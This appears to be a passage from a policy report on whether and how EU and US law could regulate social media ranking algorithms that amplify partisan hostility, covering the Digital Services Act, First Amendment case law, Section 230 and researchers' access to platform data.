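There is still a reasonable case for including it. Under the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, companies should consider lawful content that contributes to a risk and account for algorithmic amplification. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, lists such amplification among the risks to civic discourse in its first report. The Board adds that systemic risks concern design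 and large-scale effects, not individual posts. On that reading, a ranking that keeps giving furious replies more reach could be a systemic risk, though a single furious reply to a minister is not.

Amplification can't be the whole harm, however, because every ranking amplifies something. A regulator would have to say what damage follows, and the answer differs for the three outcomes:

- *Hostile messages sent to opponents* fit the Act best. If abuse makes people stop posting or decide not to run for office, it affects their freedom of expression as well as civic discourse. A regulator would need evidence that people had withdrawn, which toxicity scores don't provide.
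- *Hostile posts about opponents* are a harder case, because harsh criticism of a party is part of civic discourse. The regulator would have to separate it from threats and dehumanizing abuse.
- *Feelings towards opponents* are the weakest basis for a legal duty. People are entitled to dislike a party. Dislike might count if it led to violence or to attempts to overturn elections, but the six-month test of five rankings found no significant change in support for partisan violence.

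Companies have mostly avoided the question of whether their own algorithms contribute to partisan hostility. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, a review by two civil-society groups, found that in the risk reports published in November 2025, companies still blamed threats to civic discourse mainly on "bad actors". A company that looks only for trolls and fake accounts won't examine how its own ranking handles quarrels between ordinary users.

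*Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticizes the regulators on the Board for not showing in their report which sources support which claims. This criticism is a reason not to treat the Board's list as proof that amplification harms civic discourse.

### How large an effect would justify a remedy?

The Act sets no minimum level of harm. Under the recitals, companies should weigh how severe and how probable a harm is, and may also consider how many people it could affect and how hard it would be to reverse. Any remedy must also be proportionate, with particular attention to freedom of expression. A small effect could therefore justify an inexpensive change that hides nothing, but not one that makes a lot of lawful speech hard to find.

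Small average effects can involve many people. Suppose that 45 million users have an average thermometer gap of 40 degrees, with a standard deviation of 35, roughly as in the American experiments. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 7.7% of users have a gap above 90 degrees. Reducing everyone's gap by 1.5 degrees, the estimate from the six-month test, would lower that share to about 7.1%:

$$45{,}000{,}000 \times (0.0766 - 0.0706) \approx 270{,}000$$

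A regulator would mislead the public by announcing that the change would free 270,000 people from extreme partisan dislike, because each of those people would have moved by only 1.5 degrees, in many cases from 91 to 89.5. A better case for a remedy would rest on something that matters in itself, such as the number of threats candidates receive.

The Commission needs less proof to fault a company's risk assessment than to require a new ranking. In the TikTok design case, it relied on the company's risk reports, internal data and answers to questions, as well as published research and interviews with experts. It argued that the design "may lead to compulsive behaviour" and that TikTok had ignored warning signs, such as how long minors used the app at night. It did not estimate how many people had been harmed.

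By the same logic, the Commission could object if a platform weighted replies heavily without checking whether this spread hostility. The risk only has to be foreseeable, and the audit of Twitter's feed and the experiments on X are enough to show that it is. The Commission would also need good evidence that a particular ranking works before it could insist that a platform use it.

That evidence is thinner in Europe than in the United States. The Act covers risks in the EU and requires companies to consider regional and linguistic differences, but the experiments that reduced partisan dislike all took place among Americans around a presidential election. A ranking that makes Democrats slightly warmer towards Republicans might not reduce hostility in a country with six parties. Article 35 lists testing algorithms as a possible measure, so the most defensible first step would be to press a platform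 to run a similar experiment in several European countries.

### What the US Constitution allows

The First Amendment restricts governments, not companies. X may choose to rank insults lower, but a state that orders it to do so must defend the order in court.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how platforms could moderate political speech. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined the laws' full range of applications. The majority also explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards. A state can't override those choices merely because it wants a better balance of views.

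The majority left open how the law treats feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without applying any content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that a feed which automatically shows people whatever they seem to like might get less protection. Engagement ranking comes close to that description, but most platforms combine it with rules against spam and abuse, so courts would have to look at how each system works. A platform that used bridging-based ranking because it valued agreement might have a stronger claim to protection than one that only maximized replies.

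The wording of a law also affects how strictly a court reviews it. A rule requiring platforms to show fewer attacks on political opponents depends on what the posts say, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A limit on the weight platforms give to replies in ranking posts applies regardless of what the replies say, so its defenders could argue for a more lenient test, which asks whether the rule serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

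*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) suggests what proof courts expect. The Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, objecting that most of the research was correlational and that the measured effects were small and no different from those of other media. Randomized experiments on feeds address the first objection but not the second, since brief conversations and videos change partisan feelings more than feeds do.

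In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), a cable television case, the Court applied the more lenient test. The government still had to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it directly and materially. A limit on reply weights might fail even this test for now, because no platform has published figures on how such a limit affects hostility.

### Lawsuits and proposed laws

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Judges disagree about whether it also protects a platform's decision to recommend a post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court let a mother sue over a video that TikTok had recommended to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting the "blackout challenge" it showed. The court drew on *Moody* and reasoned that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech,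 so Section 230 did not protect them.

Another appeals court reached the opposite result in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The daughter of a man murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalize the killer. The court held that choosing and arranging users' posts is part of publishing them, so Section 230 barred the claim.

Even without Section 230, lawsuits would be a poor remedy for partisan hostility. A plaintiff has to show that the platform caused an injury the law recognizes, and being disliked by supporters of another political party does not qualify. If a recommendation is the company's own speech, the company can also claim First Amendment protection for it.

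American lawmakers have mostly tried to protect children or prevent physical harm. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalised "addictive feeds" for minors. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block California's feed restrictions as a whole, partly because whether a ranking counts as expression depends on how it works. The Algorithm Accountability Act, which two senators proposed in November 2025, would make platforms liable when their recommendations foreseeably contribute to bodily injury or death.

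A California bill, SB 771, came closer to addressing hostility. It would have exposed large platforms to heavy penalties if their algorithms delivered content that violated the state's civil rights laws, including its laws on threats and intimidation, but it would not have covered ordinary contempt for the other party. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

Other federal proposals would require platforms to disclose data or give users a choice of feed. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act, first introduced in 2019, would require platforms to offer a version of the feed that used no data about users except what they had knowingly provided for that purpose. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would open company data to approved researchers. But transparency rules can also face First Amendment challenges. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked parts of a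 California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. A law that required companies to disclose ranking weights and test results, but not to define hate speech, would probably be easier to defend.

The United Kingdom falls between the two systems. Its Online Safety Act of 2023 affects ranking mainly through duties to protect children and limit illegal content. The Act also provides for tools that let adults on the largest services filter out abuse that targets people for characteristics such as race, religion or sex, but the listed characteristics do not include political affiliation.

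### Three kinds of rule

Transparency rules need the least evidence, because they restrict the least speech and can produce the evidence that other rules require:

| Rule | European example | What its supporters need to show | Present evidence on hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and data access | Articles 27 and 40 | A plausible risk that outsiders can't assess without the information | Strong enough, since audits found more hostile posts in some ranked feeds |
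| User choice | Article 38 | That people want the option and can find it | Polls support an easy switch, but switching hasn't reduced partisan dislike |
| Duties about outcomes | Articles 34 and 35 | That ranking contributes to a defined harm, and that a remedy reduces it at an acceptable cost to speech | Small improvements, from American volunteers |

One free-speech objection to outcome duties is that a government with the power to punish platforms for spreading hostility has an interest in deciding that its critics are the hostile ones. Even a neutral rule could reduce the opposition's reach more than the government's, as it probably would have in the German trending topics, and many voters would see that as censorship.

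Vague duties also give companies a reason to be overcautious. If a platform risks a fine for showing too much hostility but none for hiding a legitimate complaint, it will tend to hide both. A numerical target would be worse, because a platform told to halve the number of hostile posts could comply by showing fewer political posts or by choosing a classifier that misses sarcasm.

Supporters of outcome duties can reply that companies with a commercial interest in the result already decide which posts get attention. Ranking a post lower leaves it available to anyone who looks for it, and its author has no right to appear in a stranger's feed. Supporters can add that the weaker rules do little for the people being attacked. A candidate who receives hundreds of threats gains nothing from a clear explanation of the ranking or from switching her own feed to chronological order.

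This is a good argument for a duty to reduce threats and coordinated abuse, where the harm is clear and much of the content is already illegal, but a weak one for a duty to improve people's feelings about the other party. The European approach is easier to defend when regulators require a company to test its ranking and justify what it does with the results, but let it choose the remedy.

### What researchers can't prove without data

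All these rules depend on evidence that platforms control. The study of nine countries used a complete day of tweets from 2022, and Twitter ended free access for researchers the following year. Article 40 is supposed to restore some of that access. Qualifying researchers can collect publicly accessible platform data, and "vetted" researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU.

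Progress has been slow on both. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) describes inadequate access to public data on the two companies' platforms. Meta has since made binding promises about how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. But the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* (30 November 2026) mentions no promise about research data.

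Rules for vetted researchers' access to platforms' internal data took effect in October 2025. In May 2026 the European Commission was still meeting platforms to help launch the first requests, according to its *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

X's fine included €40 million for obstructing researchers. X has promised to screen applications faster, provide public data for free and stop forbidding eligible researchers from scraping it (collecting it automatically from the site). The European Commission accepted X's action plan and gave the company six months from July to carry it out (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026), although the Board had judged the overall plan insufficient, partly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit.

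Access alone may not be enough. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe a test of the official research tools of Instagram and TikTok. Their team ran artificial accounts during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, recorded every post the accounts received, and then looked for the same posts through the tools. They found three kinds of gap:

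- *Missing posts.* Instagram's tool left out 49.35% of the posts because it excludes accounts with too few followers. Within weeks, between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts had become unavailable, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts.
- *Missing details.* TikTok's tool supplied 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sends with a post. The missing fields included many of the labels that show whether a platform has moderated or downranked something.
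- *Limits on use.* Meta allowed 1,000 queries a week, which the comments on a handful of viral posts could use up.

Missing posts can make a platform look less hostile than it was. Suppose users see 10,000 political posts, 1,000 of them hostile. Before researchers collect them, 40% of the hostile posts and 15% of the others disappear. The researchers find 600 hostile posts among 8,250, or about 7% instead of 10%. If the platform deletes hostile posts faster the next year, hostility will seem to have fallen even if users saw just as much of it.

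Without the labels, researchers can't tell whether a hostile post reached few people because the platform ranked it lower or because readers ignored it. Public data also doesn't show which posts appeared in each person's feed, so researchers can't use it to calculate algorithmic amplification. Bekavac and Palmieri argue that researchers therefore need to scrape data independently to check what the official tools omit. X's promise removes a contractual ban on scraping but doesn't rule out technical barriers.

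Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access to their data, because a complete record of what people read could reveal their politics, health or sexuality. But privacy is a better reason to make access secure than to deny it. Bekavac and Palmieri also point out that X sold equivalent data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

The most useful internal data would probably be the results of experiments that platforms have already run. A company that tests a new ranking weight for replies on a million users could count the hostile posts those users saw and the hostile replies they wrote. Article 40 lets regulators demand an explanation of how a platform tests its algorithms, and vetted researchers could request the test results. It does not give researchers a right to run new experiments on the feed, so they will still need browser extensions or the company's cooperation to test a ranking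 the company has never tried.
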